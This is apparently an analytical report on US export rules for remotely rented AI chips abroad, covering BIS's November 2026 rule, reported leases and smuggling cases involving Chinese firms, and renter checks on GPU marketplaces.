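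According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, it is also unclear whether the rule requires a data centre to add together the computing power of separate customers at the same site. If two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 400 H100s, each has about 6.3 million TPP, but together they have 12.7 million. Katten advise tracking the computing power allocated to each "customer group". A cautious operator would calculate both the separate and combined totals, because the threshold refers to access for "companies" in the plural.

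Section 744.24 does not cover data centres in the United States. Chips installed there have not left the country, and the export regulations define an in-country transfer as one within a foreign country, as the National Law Review explains. A Chinese company could therefore rent 5,000 H100s in Texas without triggering this provision, though other restrictions might stop it if, for example, it was under US sanctions. The unfinished 2024 rule would have complemented section 744.24 by covering foreigners who rent from US providers, including this customer, but it is not in force.

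### When is computing power "for" a restricted-country company?

The words "to or for" in the rule are aimed at intermediaries. Without "for", a Chinese company could ask a firm in Singapore to rent the chips on its behalf, and the data centre would be supplying only the Singapore firm. The rule covers direct and indirect access, and another National Law Review (2026) article confirms that this includes access through an intermediary.

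The rule's introduction gives three examples of indirect access. In each, a data centre knowingly serves a customer from an unrestricted country, and that customer trains models for a restricted-country company, takes part in training them, or provides models to it. The last example could make the rule very broad. For instance, a Singapore developer might rent 2,000 H100s and sell access to its model to thousands of clients worldwide, one of them Chinese. BIS seems unlikely to count all 2,000 chips as being "for" that client, but a data centre would need some way to decide how many to count.

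In the earlier example, a Singapore company leased 2,000 chips in Malaysia and rented the whole cluster to a second company. If the chips are H100s and the second company has a Chinese parent, that company receives about 31.7 million TPP, and the rule is clearly meant to control this kind of arrangement. The location of the chips and the nationality of the account holder no longer matter.

However, the rule applies only if someone who makes a transfer has "knowledge" of the use. Export law defines knowledge broadly, to include awareness that something is highly probable, so the data centre can't ignore obvious signs. But if the Singapore company conceals the sublease well, the data centre that has the chips may not have knowledge of the use. The Singapore company does have that knowledge, but it doesn't own or operate the chips.

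It is unclear whether the Singapore company would itself need a licence. It might be an "other party making the transfer", particularly if it had taken the servers as bare metal and controlled everything that ran on them. WilmerHale read the requirement as covering anyone who possesses or is responsible for the hardware, which would probably include such a tenant. A reseller that only issues logins fits that description less well. The rule covers computing power that passes through resellers, but is less clear about what a reseller must do.

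### What must sellers and data centres find out?

Under a note to section 744.24, a seller of chips or servers that wants to show it lacked knowledge should obtain enough information about the data centre's checks on its customers, and be able to give it to BIS. Those checks should cover whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls any of the customers.

If the data centre can't or won't provide this information, that is a "red flag", and BIS will presume that the seller knows of a prohibited use. The seller must then either resolve the red flag before shipping, perhaps by getting the information elsewhere, or obtain a licence. An unanswered question therefore counts against the seller, whereas under an ordinary knowledge test it would be safer asking nothing. Data centres that want to buy more chips also have a good reason to keep proper customer files.

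The question about ownership is wider than the licence test, which depends on where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. If a Chinese investor owns 30 percent of a Singapore company, the company may have no Chinese parent, but the data centre should still find out about the investor. According to the National Law Review, BIS wants this information because it expects companies to use restructurings and spin-offs to avoid the rule. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) suggests that BIS may also be interpreting "ultimate parent" broadly, to cover control as well as ownership.

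The note addresses sales to the data centre and the data centre's dealings with its own customers, but a subtenant is one level further down, as a customer of the customer. The "to or for" wording still covers the subtenant if the data centre knows about it, but the note contains no instruction for the data centre to obtain its tenant's customer list. An ownership check would not reveal the subtenant either. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects data centres to need to know more about their customers' customers, and warns that existing contracts may not give them the right to ask.

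Sellers must also include a notice with covered goods shipped without a licence, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). The notice must state that serving restricted-country companies above the threshold requires BIS's permission, that whoever changes the use must obtain that permission, and that the recipient must follow BIS's guidance on customer checks. The seller must keep a record of the notice. A chip maker thus notifies a server maker, which notifies a data centre. But a tenant that rents the servers remotely receives no goods, so it gets no notice unless the data centre includes one in its contract.

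The table shows how these duties apply to the companies in a rental chain. The entries for tenants, resellers and brokers are inferences from the rule's wording, which BIS may interpret differently.

| Company | What the rule asks of it | Where the duty may stop short |
|---|---|---|
| Chip or server seller | Obtain the data centre's customer checks, resolve red flags, send the written notice, get a licence if it knows of a prohibited use | Depends on the data centre's account of its customers |
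| Data centre owner or operator | Supply information on its checks, watch for changes of use, get a licence before serving restricted-country companies above the threshold | The ownership question covers its own customers, who may not be the users |
| Neocloud or tenant that controls a leased cluster | Probably a licence if it knowingly sublets above the threshold | It may argue that only the chip owner makes a transfer |
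| Reseller that only issues logins | No clear duty of its own | Its knowledge may never reach the data centre |
| Broker that only makes introductions | No clear duty of its own | The data centre has a contract with the user and can ask directly |

Private contracts can fill some of these gaps. Katten says "an opaque reseller or broker arrangement" can trigger the licence requirement, even in an allied country. It recommends that data centres forbid restricted-country use and resale, and reserve the right to audit, suspend and terminate. A total ban on resale would be simple to state, but it would also rule out ordinary subletting of spare capacity. A data centre that depends on neoclouds might prefer to allow resale only if it is told the name of each new user.

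### Leases that began before the rule

The rule has no exemption for existing customers. A data centre that already provided a "significant volume" of computing power to restricted-country companies must get a licence within 90 days of the effective date, by 17 February 2027, if it wants to continue. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer stress that it must have the licence by then, so an application still pending with BIS would not be enough.

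The provision doesn't define "significant", although WilmerHale thinks BIS has the 12 million threshold in mind. It also doesn't say which prohibition a data centre would break if it carried on without a licence. It warns only of "future export restrictions". That threat is serious for a neocloud that needs new chips every year to stay competitive, but less serious for a company that has bought all the chips it wants.

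BIS also claims that some existing leases were already illegal. It argues that the 2023 wording, "for an entity", has always covered chips exported on behalf of a restricted-country company. In BIS's view, this includes chips that such a company bought, directly or indirectly, and chips in a data centre where it was the "exclusive or primary" remote user, with more than 50 percent of the computing capacity. This older control is separate from the new one, and the two tests can give different answers for the same customer. The table applies both tests to four hypothetical data centres abroad, each with one restricted-country customer.

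| H100s at the site | H100s the customer rents | Share of the site | TPP the customer receives | Older test: more than 50%? | New test: more than 12 million TPP? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 300 | 60% | 4.7 million | Yes | No |
| 2,000 | 1,200 | 60% | 19.0 million | Yes | Yes |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 20% | 31.7 million | No | Yes |
| 10,000 | 700 | 7% | 11.1 million | No | No |

The older test covers a small data centre that exists mainly to serve one Chinese company, and the new test covers a large customer in an even larger data centre. Together they narrow the gap left by unconnected sites. The Chinese group that rented 700 H100s at each of three sites would escape both tests only if each site had at least 1,400 H100s or their equivalent. Sites that large are common enough that the group could find three without much difficulty.

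### The exception for recommender systems

A data centre does not need a licence under the new section for computing power that it provides only for a "commercial recommender system", such as software that an online shop uses to suggest products or a social media company uses to rank posts. BIS says these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. The exception does not cover any system that generates new text, images, audio, video or software, or that contains a model which does.

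To use the exception, the supplier must send BIS a report. According to Legal 500, the report includes the name of the restricted-country company, the aggregate TPP and the checks the supplier carried out. BIS will have a record of the actual user, at least for these customers.

It will be hard to confirm that the customer uses the chips only for recommendations. Recommender systems need both training and inference, as generative models do, and the provider usually can't see the customer's code. A company with a large shopping site has a good reason to rent thousands of chips, so an order of that size would not look suspicious. The exception therefore relies heavily on what the customer says it is doing, which was also the weakest part of Egan and Heim's proposed check.

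The document is also inconsistent about recommender systems. Its summary says that the licence requirement does not apply to them but, according to Katten, the introduction says that data centres serving them may continue for 90 days and then need a licence. Katten advise companies to confirm that the exception is available before relying on it.

### Does BIS have the authority?

The rule's legal basis is uncertain. Congress gave BIS power over exports in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and a company that rents out computing power does not obviously export anything. BIS took the same view in its earlier advice. WilmerHale notes that BIS also supported a bill to extend its authority to remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the extra authority.

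That bill, the Remote Access Security Act, passed the House of Representatives in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, but it had not become law when BIS issued the rule. It would let the government restrict foreign adversaries' use of controlled technology through cloud services, whereas the Chip Security Act, a separate bill, deals with where chips are located. If the Senate does not pass the Remote Access Security Act before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

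BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", which is a reasonable argument for new shipments. Export law has long restricted selling goods to buyers who will put them to a prohibited use. A chip going to Malaysia crosses a border, and BIS can ask what the buyer will do with it before allowing the sale.

The argument is weaker for chips that are already abroad. BIS can point out that its regulations count a change in an item's end use or end user as an in-country transfer. A data centre could answer that it remains the end user, and that renting out computing power is the same use whether the customer is Japanese or Chinese. If a court accepted that answer, BIS could still question sellers about new shipments, but it would lose much of its control over later changes of customer. Intermediaries would then matter even more, because a data centre could pass every check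 at the time of sale and later rent to a different customer.

BIS's account of past leases has attracted sharper criticism. Morrison Foerster call its claims "contestable", and Holland & Knight put the word "clarification" in quotation marks. The National Law Review says BIS is in effect applying a new prohibition retroactively. Companies had reason to think renting was lawful, given BIS's published advice and the lack of any mention of remote access in the 2023 rule.

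The two positions can be reconciled. BIS could say that its old advice concerned ordinary cloud services, while the 2023 rule covered data centres built and equipped mainly for one Chinese customer, whose chips could reasonably be described as bought "for" that customer. But BIS did not publish the 50 percent figure until 2026, so a company that signed a lease in 2024 could not have known that 45 percent was acceptable and 55 percent was not.

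BIS has nevertheless asked companies that broke the older requirement to report themselves. Data centres and suppliers that do so may be admitting to a violation that a court would not recognise. Katten recommends taking legal advice before reporting. If enough companies report, BIS could get its first systematic information on which Chinese companies have been renting chips abroad and through whom.

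### Rules in the countries where the data centres are

The United States is also putting pressure on the governments of countries that host data centres. The November rule requires a licence to send advanced chips, whatever their intended use, to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. According to Holland & Knight, the rule also covers the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for transactions that involve only approved companies. Exports to buyers in the five countries need no licence under this provision if the buyer's headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States. The exporter must still send BIS a monthly report listing the parties, their ultimate parents, any additional end users, and the type and number of chips.

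A US company that uses this exclusion must still check who rents the chips. For example, it can bring 5,000 H100s into Malaysia without the new country licence, but it still needs a licence under section 744.24 if it knows that the data centre will provide more than 757 of them to a Chinese company. WilmerHale confirms that section 744.24 makes no exception for data centres that US companies operate.

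BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and that it may respond with import restrictions or tighter chip licensing. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The Malaysian government could use those figures to notice missing chips, or a data centre that uses far less electricity than its declared chips would need, but not to identify who was renting the chips.

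## What do the known cases of leased and subleased clusters show?

Journalists have reported several deals in which Chinese companies rented, or may have rented, advanced Nvidia chips outside China. In some, the provider knew who its customer was, and no rule clearly forbade the lease. In others, intermediaries made the user hard to identify. News reports often discuss both kinds of deal alongside smuggling, in which someone physically moves chips into China. These are different problems, because a better customer check would have changed little where the provider already knew the user, and it can't track a chip after it has been moved.

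### Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance rent openly

The largest reported lease by number of chips is Tencent's. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, which draws on reporting by the Financial Times and CNBC, the Chinese technology company has a deal with the American cloud provider Oracle to lease 100,000 GPUs in Southeast Asian data centres. The article doesn't give the deal's date or the chip model. Even if all the chips were H100s, which are less powerful than Nvidia's newer models, Tencent would receive about 1.6 billion TPP, or 132 times the threshold in the November 2026 rule.

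As reported, the deal has no intermediary. Oracle's customer is one of the best-known companies in China, so Oracle would have learned nothing new from a customer check.

The lease was also probably lawful when the companies made it, because US rules did not yet clearly cover renting chips abroad. This is uncertain because of BIS's later claim about customers that use more than half of a data centre. A customer with 100,000 chips could easily be the main user of a site, depending on how Oracle has spread the chips across its sites.

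The Chinese companies Alibaba and ByteDance have also made similar arrangements. According to a Financial Times report summarized in Jacobs's *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore*, they were training their newest language models in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia. They leased capacity from non-Chinese operators, which owned the chips and kept legal control of them. The practice grew after April 2025, when the US government tightened export controls on the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market.

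The Financial Times relied on unnamed people with knowledge of the deals, and Jacobs's account doesn't name the operators or give the number of chips. But one data-centre executive in Singapore called leasing "an obvious choice" for Chinese customers who wanted to comply with US rules. Operators who talk this way presumably know that some of their customers are Chinese.

### Moonshot looks for chips in Thailand and Europe

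Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi language models, held talks with at least one European data centre about clusters of 8,000 or more Nvidia Blackwell GPUs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*, which is based on CNBC's reporting. Moonshot wanted the GPUs mainly for inference, though it also asked about training. The reports describe no signed lease.

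The proposed terms suggest that providers knew they were dealing with a Chinese company. One of CNBC's sources mentioned a proposal that Moonshot pay 30 to 50 percent more upfront than a non-Chinese customer would. Tom's Hardware explains that neoclouds and their lenders were allowing for the risk that the United States would ban such leases.

No US rule clearly prevented the lease at the time. Under the November 2026 rule, a European data centre would need a licence, because 8,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips provide 288 million TPP, 24 times the threshold.

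The talks in Europe came after the White House said that Moonshot had used Blackwell chips through a facility in Thailand. Tom's Hardware briefly reported the claim without naming the facility's operator or saying how many chips Moonshot used. It also didn't say whether Moonshot held the account itself or went through another company, so the Thai case could be an open lease like Tencent's or a concealed one.

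### Megaspeed, Aivres and an Alibaba subsidiary

Much more is known about Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, because Reuters reviewed its internal records. AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026), which carries the Reuters investigation, describes 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025 worth US$13.3 billion in total (S$16.7 billion, the figure in the headline). The total overstates the size of the business because it includes deposits, loans, amendments and overlapping transactions, according to The Standard's *Megaspeed's $13 billion in AI computing deals*. Reuters could not establish which of the deals went ahead.

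Megaspeed bought much of its hardware from Aivres Systems, a California company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. Aivres was called Inspur, like its Chinese parent, until the United States put Inspur companies on the Entity List in March 2023. According to CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips*, the government did not list the California subsidiary, which kept its close relationship with Nvidia. The Indian Express' *How a blacklisted Chinese tech giant kept buying America’s best AI chips*, which carries a New York Times investigation, reports that Aivres shipped at least $5.6 billion of advanced technology to Southeast Asia over the 23 months to February 2026, more than half of it Blackwell equipment.

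Aivres sold servers to Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary. Megaspeed's Singapore and Malaysian companies had about $300 million of cloud-service agreements with each other. Some of the largest entries in the records concern a customer called Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company that Alibaba owns. In March 2025 Megaspeed recorded a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing "modules" and another of $1.52 billion for 440 Blackwell systems, both under an agreement that ran until March 2028.

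Two of Apex's deals closely match Speedmatrix's purchases. One is a $445 million agreement for 2,248 computing modules, the same as the number of H200 servers Speedmatrix ordered from Aivres. Servers of this kind normally hold eight chips, which would make 17,984 H200s.

The other is a $1.1 billion agreement to add 44,820 petaflops of capacity (one petaflop is 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second) by the end of February 2026. In July 2025, Speedmatrix recorded an order with Aivres for 249 modules of Nvidia's GB300. Dividing the capacity by the number of modules gives

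*44,820 ÷ 249 = 180 petaflops*

which is Nvidia's rating for a rack of 72 GB300 chips working on 16-bit numbers. If each module is a rack, the new capacity is exactly that of the 249 racks, or 17,928 chips. The matching numbers don't prove that Aivres delivered these machines or that Apex used them, but they suggest that Speedmatrix was buying hardware to fill Apex's orders.

This would help BIS argue that the deals already broke its 2023 rule. BIS could say that chips bought to fill an order from Alibaba's subsidiary were "for" Alibaba. Megaspeed could reply that it bought the chips for its own cloud business and point to BIS's earlier advice on renting. Reuters could not establish whether any required licences were in place.

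### Who knew about Alibaba?

Megaspeed knew that Apex was its customer, and an ordinary ownership check would have been enough to connect Apex with Alibaba. It is less clear who used the chips. Apex might have rented them for Alibaba's own researchers or for customers of Alibaba's cloud business. AsiaOne reports that the records do not identify the users or show whether Chinese companies had remote access.

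Nvidia sold to server makers such as Aivres, which sold to Megaspeed. NDTV's *Alice Huang's Ties With Gaming Tycoons And Crime Syndicates*, a summary of a Financial Times investigation, reports that server makers that want to buy Nvidia systems in bulk must show that their end customers have three years of corporate records and no Chinese majority ownership. This check applies to the company that receives the servers, so it would not exclude Apex, which would only rent them, even if Apex were wholly Chinese-owned.

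Megaspeed could meet the age requirement with a history that had little to do with chips. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist* reports that the company dates from 2015, when it was called 7Road International, and was renamed Megaspeed in March 2023. Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* repeats an earlier New York Times report that 7Road, a Chinese gaming company, created the Singapore unit in 2023. The Straits Times' dates are more specific and fit the Financial Times' account that a businesswoman named Alice Huang acquired an existing company and renamed it.

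The Financial Times also alleges that this was deliberate. In its account, several of Inspur's Chinese clients lost their supply of chips and turned to Century Huatong, a gaming company, whose executives planned to buy an offshore shell company and present it as a neocloud. Megaspeed says its business is legitimate and lawful.

The company register may not have listed everyone who controlled Megaspeed. Alice Huang was a director only from March to November 2023, but Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs described her as chief executive, chairperson and a "key controller" at the time of an investigation that began in February 2025. The authorities found insufficient evidence that she had committed an offence over possible false declarations, but police warned her for playing down her role in the company. She would have been a beneficial owner under Egan and Heim's definition if she had substantial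 control, but a provider would have had to look beyond the list of directors to find her.

Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, a month before Speedmatrix recorded the order for 249 GB300 modules. The order may never have gone through. Nvidia told the Financial Times that it had also blocked one subsidiary, which NDTV's summary does not name, and that it refuses a server maker's sale if the maker identifies Megaspeed as the buyer. The block therefore relies on server makers to identify the buyer correctly. Nvidia has since said it does not plan to sell to Aivres.

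### What have investigators established about Megaspeed?

The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 over suspected chip diversion. Its agents visited the company in June 2025 with Singaporean officials and interviewed Alice Huang, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* notes that the departments' joint statement of November 2026 announced no charges. Singapore's police are still investigating Megaspeed and six people.

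On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed, Apex and five related companies to the Entity List. The listing followed news of Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's personal relationship with Alice Huang by about two weeks. The Business Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal* quotes a Republican senator complaining that the listing had taken so long. BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies could divert advanced computing products to unauthorised users, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*. This does not amount to a finding that they have diverted any.

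Alibaba disputed the listing and said Apex had never diverted chips in violation of US restrictions. Megaspeed said in December 2025 that BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had all inspected it and found no evidence of illicit chip transfers, according to NDTV Profit's *Megaspeed Responds As Illegal Operations Allegations Surface Over Ex-Executive's Nvidia Ties*. CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* reports that Megaspeed has since hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs and review its compliance.

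These denials mainly address the allegation of smuggling. If an inspector counts every GPU in a Malaysian data centre and finds none missing, Megaspeed has good evidence that the chips have not gone to China, but Alibaba could still have used all of them over the internet.

### RiCloud AI and the whisky importer

RiCloud AI is a data-centre company in San Jose, California. Its parent, Yuxing InfoTech, is based in Shenzhen and listed in Hong Kong. CBS News found that RiCloud AI had become an Nvidia partner by December 2025, ten weeks after its incorporation. This seems inconsistent with the three years of records that Nvidia reportedly wanted from server makers' customers, though Nvidia may apply different rules to its partners. Nvidia did not answer CBS News' questions about its background checks.

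In 2026 RiCloud AI agreed to lease 300 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips to Agencia Comercial Spirits, a company in Taiwan known mainly for selling whisky. At eight chips per server, that would be 2,400 chips. The lease was worth $120 million, almost 200 times Agencia's 2025 net income of $609,000. CBS News also reports that Agencia made its data-centre commitments, which total about $500 million or more, after Yuxing's chairman, Li Qiang, became chairman of Agencia.

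Agencia, a whisky importer, announced in February that it was looking for opportunities outside whisky, but it is unlikely to need 2,400 advanced chips for its own work. It would probably rent them to others, whom CBS News does not identify. RiCloud AI may know who these customers are, particularly if its parent and Agencia share a chairman. An outsider who checked the lease would find a Taiwanese company as the customer but would not learn who uses the chips.

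Whether the lease raises an export-control question depends partly on where the servers are, which CBS News doesn't report. If they are in the United States, the November 2026 rule doesn't apply. If they are abroad, the 2023 rule might have required a licence because of RiCloud AI's Chinese parent, even if all the eventual users were Taiwanese. The US government has not accused RiCloud AI or Yuxing of wrongdoing. Agencia did not respond to CBS News.

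### Chips that reached China

Smugglers have a strong financial motive. Tom's Hardware reports that a B300 system recently sold for $2.8 million in China, compared with about $600,000 internationally. But a smuggler has to get the hardware across a border and can leave physical evidence that a renter does not.

The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* carries a Bloomberg report on a case in Shanghai, where a company offered a GB300 rack as collateral for a loan of 96 million yuan. Bloomberg took the rack's serial number from the lender's filings and used a public warranty database to trace it to its Taiwanese manufacturer, Gigabyte. Another company had described a Blackwell server at the same data centre in its loan documents.

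Shipping this equipment to China without a US licence has always been illegal. The filings are much stronger evidence than an anonymous source, but Bloomberg could not find out how the rack got to Shanghai. Bloomberg links the data centre to Alice Huang and Megaspeed but does not show that Megaspeed supplied the rack. Gigabyte would not name the original buyer and said that it follows the law.

Some servers at a Shanghai site linked to Megaspeed may have come through Aperia, a Singapore cloud company, according to a Bloomberg source cited in *Chinese Firm Founded by Alice Huang Acquired Smuggled Nvidia Chips* (Mohan, 2026). In July 2026, Singapore's police announced fraud charges against three Aperia companies, alleging that Aperia's officers falsely told Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of equipment these suppliers sold. The police did not mention Megaspeed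 or Nvidia chips in their statement, so the charges may concern other servers.

The evidence that Megaspeed itself diverted chips is weaker. The Financial Times' unnamed sources say many of the processors Megaspeed bought went on to China. NDTV cites a report that Indonesian police found rows of server racks without their GPUs at a Megaspeed subsidiary. This fits the allegation, but the company could have moved the GPUs to another site in the region.

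The New York Times found another possible route in trade records. Inspur's subsidiaries sent technology to an electronics manufacturer in Malaysia, which shipped expensive, unlabelled servers to a Chinese company called Maginfra. According to The Indian Express, Maginfra has supplied high-performance computers to Chinese universities and state-owned firms. Neither Inspur nor Maginfra responded to requests for comment.

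CBS News describes two large smuggling cases that American prosecutors have brought. In one, they accuse a California businessman of smuggling controlled chips to China through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024. He has pleaded not guilty. In the other, they accuse a co-founder of Super Micro of scheming to smuggle $2.5 billion worth of servers to Chinese customers. He denies the charges, but an alleged "fixer" in the scheme has pleaded guilty.

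### Sorting the cases

Of the eleven cases, three are open leases or proposed leases, two are rental chains that made the user hard to identify, and five involve actual or suspected physical diversion. The eleventh, Moonshot's use of chips in Thailand, cannot be classified without knowing who held the account. The table compares the six cases that involve renting.

| Case | Chips | Who knew the user? | Lawful when made? | Kind |
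|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent and Oracle, Southeast Asia | 100,000 | Oracle | Probably, unless BIS's 50 percent test applies | Open lease |
| Alibaba and ByteDance, Singapore and Malaysia | Not reported | Apparently the operators | Probably, with the same doubt | Open lease |
| Moonshot's talks in Europe | 8,000 or more | The providers | Probably, but no signed lease reported | Proposed open lease |
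| Megaspeed and Apex, mainly Southeast Asia | About 36,000 in the two matching orders | Megaspeed knew Apex; the users are not public | Disputed | Chain that hid the user from suppliers |
| RiCloud AI and Agencia | About 2,400 | Unknown | Depends partly on where the servers are | Chain that hid the user from outsiders |
| Moonshot in Thailand | Not reported | Unknown | Unclear | Cannot be sorted |

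The count is rough because some cases may overlap. Megaspeed appears twice, once for its leases and once for suspected diversion, and the Alibaba leases that the Financial Times reported could include some of Alibaba's leases with Megaspeed.

The open leases show a gap in the law. Before November 2026, Oracle could have checked Tencent as thoroughly as a bank checks its customers and still rented it the chips, because BIS had no clear rule against the lease. Customer checks become useful in such cases once a rule specifies which customers the provider must refuse.

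That gap also partly explains Megaspeed's leases to Apex. Megaspeed could apparently identify its customer easily, but the suppliers checked no further than Megaspeed. A duty to identify users further down the chain would have given Nvidia and BIS information they lacked, but it would not have stopped the deals unless someone also had the authority to refuse them.

None of the six rental cases clearly matches the earlier example of the Singapore company that sublet 2,000 chips in Malaysia, in which a provider checked its customer carefully and was then deceived about a subtenant. The clearest allegations of deception concern hardware sales, such as the allegation that Aperia made false statements to server makers. Hidden subleases may be rare, or the companies involved may hide them well.

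### The cases that nobody reports

The known cases can't show how common hidden subleases are, because those that stay hidden go unreported. Suppose there were 100 open leases and 100 hidden ones, and journalists found 20 percent of the open leases but only 2 percent of the hidden ones. They would report 20 open leases and 2 hidden ones, and a reader might conclude that about 9 percent of leases had hidden users, when the true figure was 50 percent.

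The published cases could also make concealment look more common than it is, if journalists find hidden leases more easily than open ones. Journalists have more reason to investigate a whisky importer with 300 AI servers than a routine lease from a large cloud company. Nobody knows what share of either kind of lease gets detected, so the cases cannot be used to estimate the rate of evasion.

The way each case became public suggests which kinds of cases remain unknown. Reuters saw Megaspeed's internal records, which few companies would let a journalist read. RiCloud AI's parent and Agencia are listed on stock exchanges, so they must publish business information that private companies could withhold. The New York Times traced Aivres through shipment records, but a sublease of chips that stay in place creates no new shipment.

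Small leases are also missing from the table. The smallest rental with a reported size involves about 2,400 B300s, which together provide nearly 11 times the November 2026 threshold. A company that rented 700 H100s through a reseller would attract far less attention.

Most of the evidence comes from a period when Chinese companies could rent chips in their own names and had little reason to pay an intermediary to hide their identity. The November 2026 rule, and Nvidia's reported condition that cloud partners provide at least 51 percent of their services to non-Chinese firms, make open leases harder to obtain. Some customers will apply for licences or buy Chinese chips instead, but others may now have a reason to hide, so concealed subleases could become more common.

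## How much can be rented through GPU marketplaces, and who checks the renter?

Most leases in the known cases involved thousands of chips, and companies negotiated them one at a time. A GPU marketplace lets many chip owners rent to many customers, often for a few hours and with little or no negotiation. The company that runs it can have thousands of customers its staff have never spoken to, so marketplaces look like an obvious way around a customer check. How much this matters depends on what marketplaces require of renters and how many good chips they offer in one place.

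### How a marketplace works

On Vast.ai, one of the largest marketplaces, the owner of a machine lists it, sets the longest rental it will accept, and can stop taking new rentals whenever it needs the chips back. *For Neoclouds*, Vast.ai's page for cloud companies with spare capacity, offers owners 75 percent of the revenue. A renter searches the offers, pays Vast.ai and gets a login. Nanos, Nishball and Patel reviewed the service for the research company SemiAnalysis in *Vast.ai*. Their login led to a container, an isolated software environment on someone else's machine. They could see which country the machine was in, but not who owned it.

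San Francisco Compute works more like a commodities exchange. Under its *Terms of Service* (2025), each listing gives a price, start time, duration and region, and the number and type of machines. If customers find nothing suitable, they can leave an order open, and the company holds their money until it fills the order or they cancel. With the company's permission, customers can also resell time they have bought but don't need. This is a kind of subletting, but it happens on the platform, so the company knows which account the time went to.

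Marketplaces follow three main designs. In one, customers contract with a company that sells capacity from professional data centres it has vetted. San Francisco Compute is closest to this design. Peer-to-peer platforms accept almost any owner. Vast.ai's *Turn Idle GPUs Into Revenue* invites both data centres and people with one to four servers at home, and *Amid an A.I. Chip Shortage, the GPU Rental Market Is Booming* (2024) reported that some machines on Vast.ai were in their owners' garages. Blockchain-based networks, such as Akash and io.net, record rentals or payments on a shared ledger that no single company controls, and often pay owners in the network's own digital token.

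On many platforms, the owner and the renter have no contract with each other. TensorDock, another peer-to-peer platform, signs a *Supplier Hosting Agreement* (2024) with owners, who may be individuals, and has separate terms for renters. The owner doesn't need to know who is using the machine, so if the platform doesn't check the renter, probably nobody does.

### What do platforms ask of owners and renters?

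Vast.ai marks machines as "verified" based on automated tests of their health and performance, according to its *Understanding Verification*. The label doesn't show who owns them. Owners who want the separate "secure cloud" label must submit security certificates and pass a KYC check, and fewer than 10 percent have the label. Vast.ai has a commercial reason to check these owners, because businesses want reassurance before putting their data on a stranger's machine. It has less commercial reason to check renters, because owners mostly want to be paid.

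Vast.ai takes payment by card or through the cryptocurrency companies Coinbase and Crypto.com. San Francisco Compute takes cards or advance payment. A card is indirect evidence of identity, since a bank has usually checked the cardholder, but the platform doesn't get the bank's records.

Some platforms ask for more. MicroDC, a small platform with unusually strict terms, requires owners and renters to upload government identification and pass a liveness check, which tests whether a real person is present. San Francisco Compute requires every user, including each employee of a company, to apply for an account, and forbids customers to share logins. It nevertheless gives "no warranty as to the identity, character or conduct of customers". Lawyers write such disclaimers to limit liability, so this one doesn't show that the company neglects its checks, but a data centre could not treat those checks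 as a guarantee. Akash asks users to confirm that they are adults, or minors under a parent's supervision, and that they have authority to act for any company they represent.

Platforms also ask users to make declarations about who and where they are. According to ConductAtlas' *Export Controls and Sanctions Compliance*, users of RunPod, a GPU rental platform, must declare that they are not on US sanctions lists, not in or controlled from places such as Iran, North Korea or Crimea, and not acting for the Venezuelan government. San Francisco Compute's declaration also covers Russia, Belarus, companies on the Entity List and anyone acting for them. Neither list of places includes China, so a Shanghai company that is on no US list, and has no connection to anyone who is, could truthfully make both declarations. San Francisco Compute also requires customers to obey US export rules in general,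 but customers would have to work out for themselves whether those rules applied.

San Francisco Compute and dstack, which offers a GPU marketplace among other services, both ban cryptocurrency mining. The ban presumably protects them from people with stolen payment cards, since mining turns chip time directly into money. It gives a platform grounds to close an account but doesn't help identify the account holder.

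| What the renter provides | Example | What the platform learns | What it still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card payment | Vast.ai | Someone has a working card | Whom the cardholder works for |
| Cryptocurrency payment | Vast.ai | The money has arrived | Who sent it, unless the payment company shares its records |
| Declaration about sanctions | RunPod | The renter has accepted a legal risk | Whether the declaration is true, or whether the renter has a Chinese parent |
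| Application from every user | San Francisco Compute | A name for each login | Whether the user is working for someone else |
| Identity document and liveness check | MicroDC | A real person opened the account | Who owns the company behind that person |

### Smart contracts in 2024

Quartz's *Nvidia chips are banned in China* cites an August 2024 Wall Street Journal report that Chinese AI engineers were using brokers to reach Nvidia chips abroad, and that some did so anonymously. A matching but more detailed account in the Israeli newspaper Globes describes Derek Aw, a former bitcoin miner who persuaded investors in Dubai and the United States to pay for servers containing H100s. In June 2024, his company put more than 300 of these servers in a data centre in Brisbane, Australia. Three weeks later, a company in Beijing was using them.

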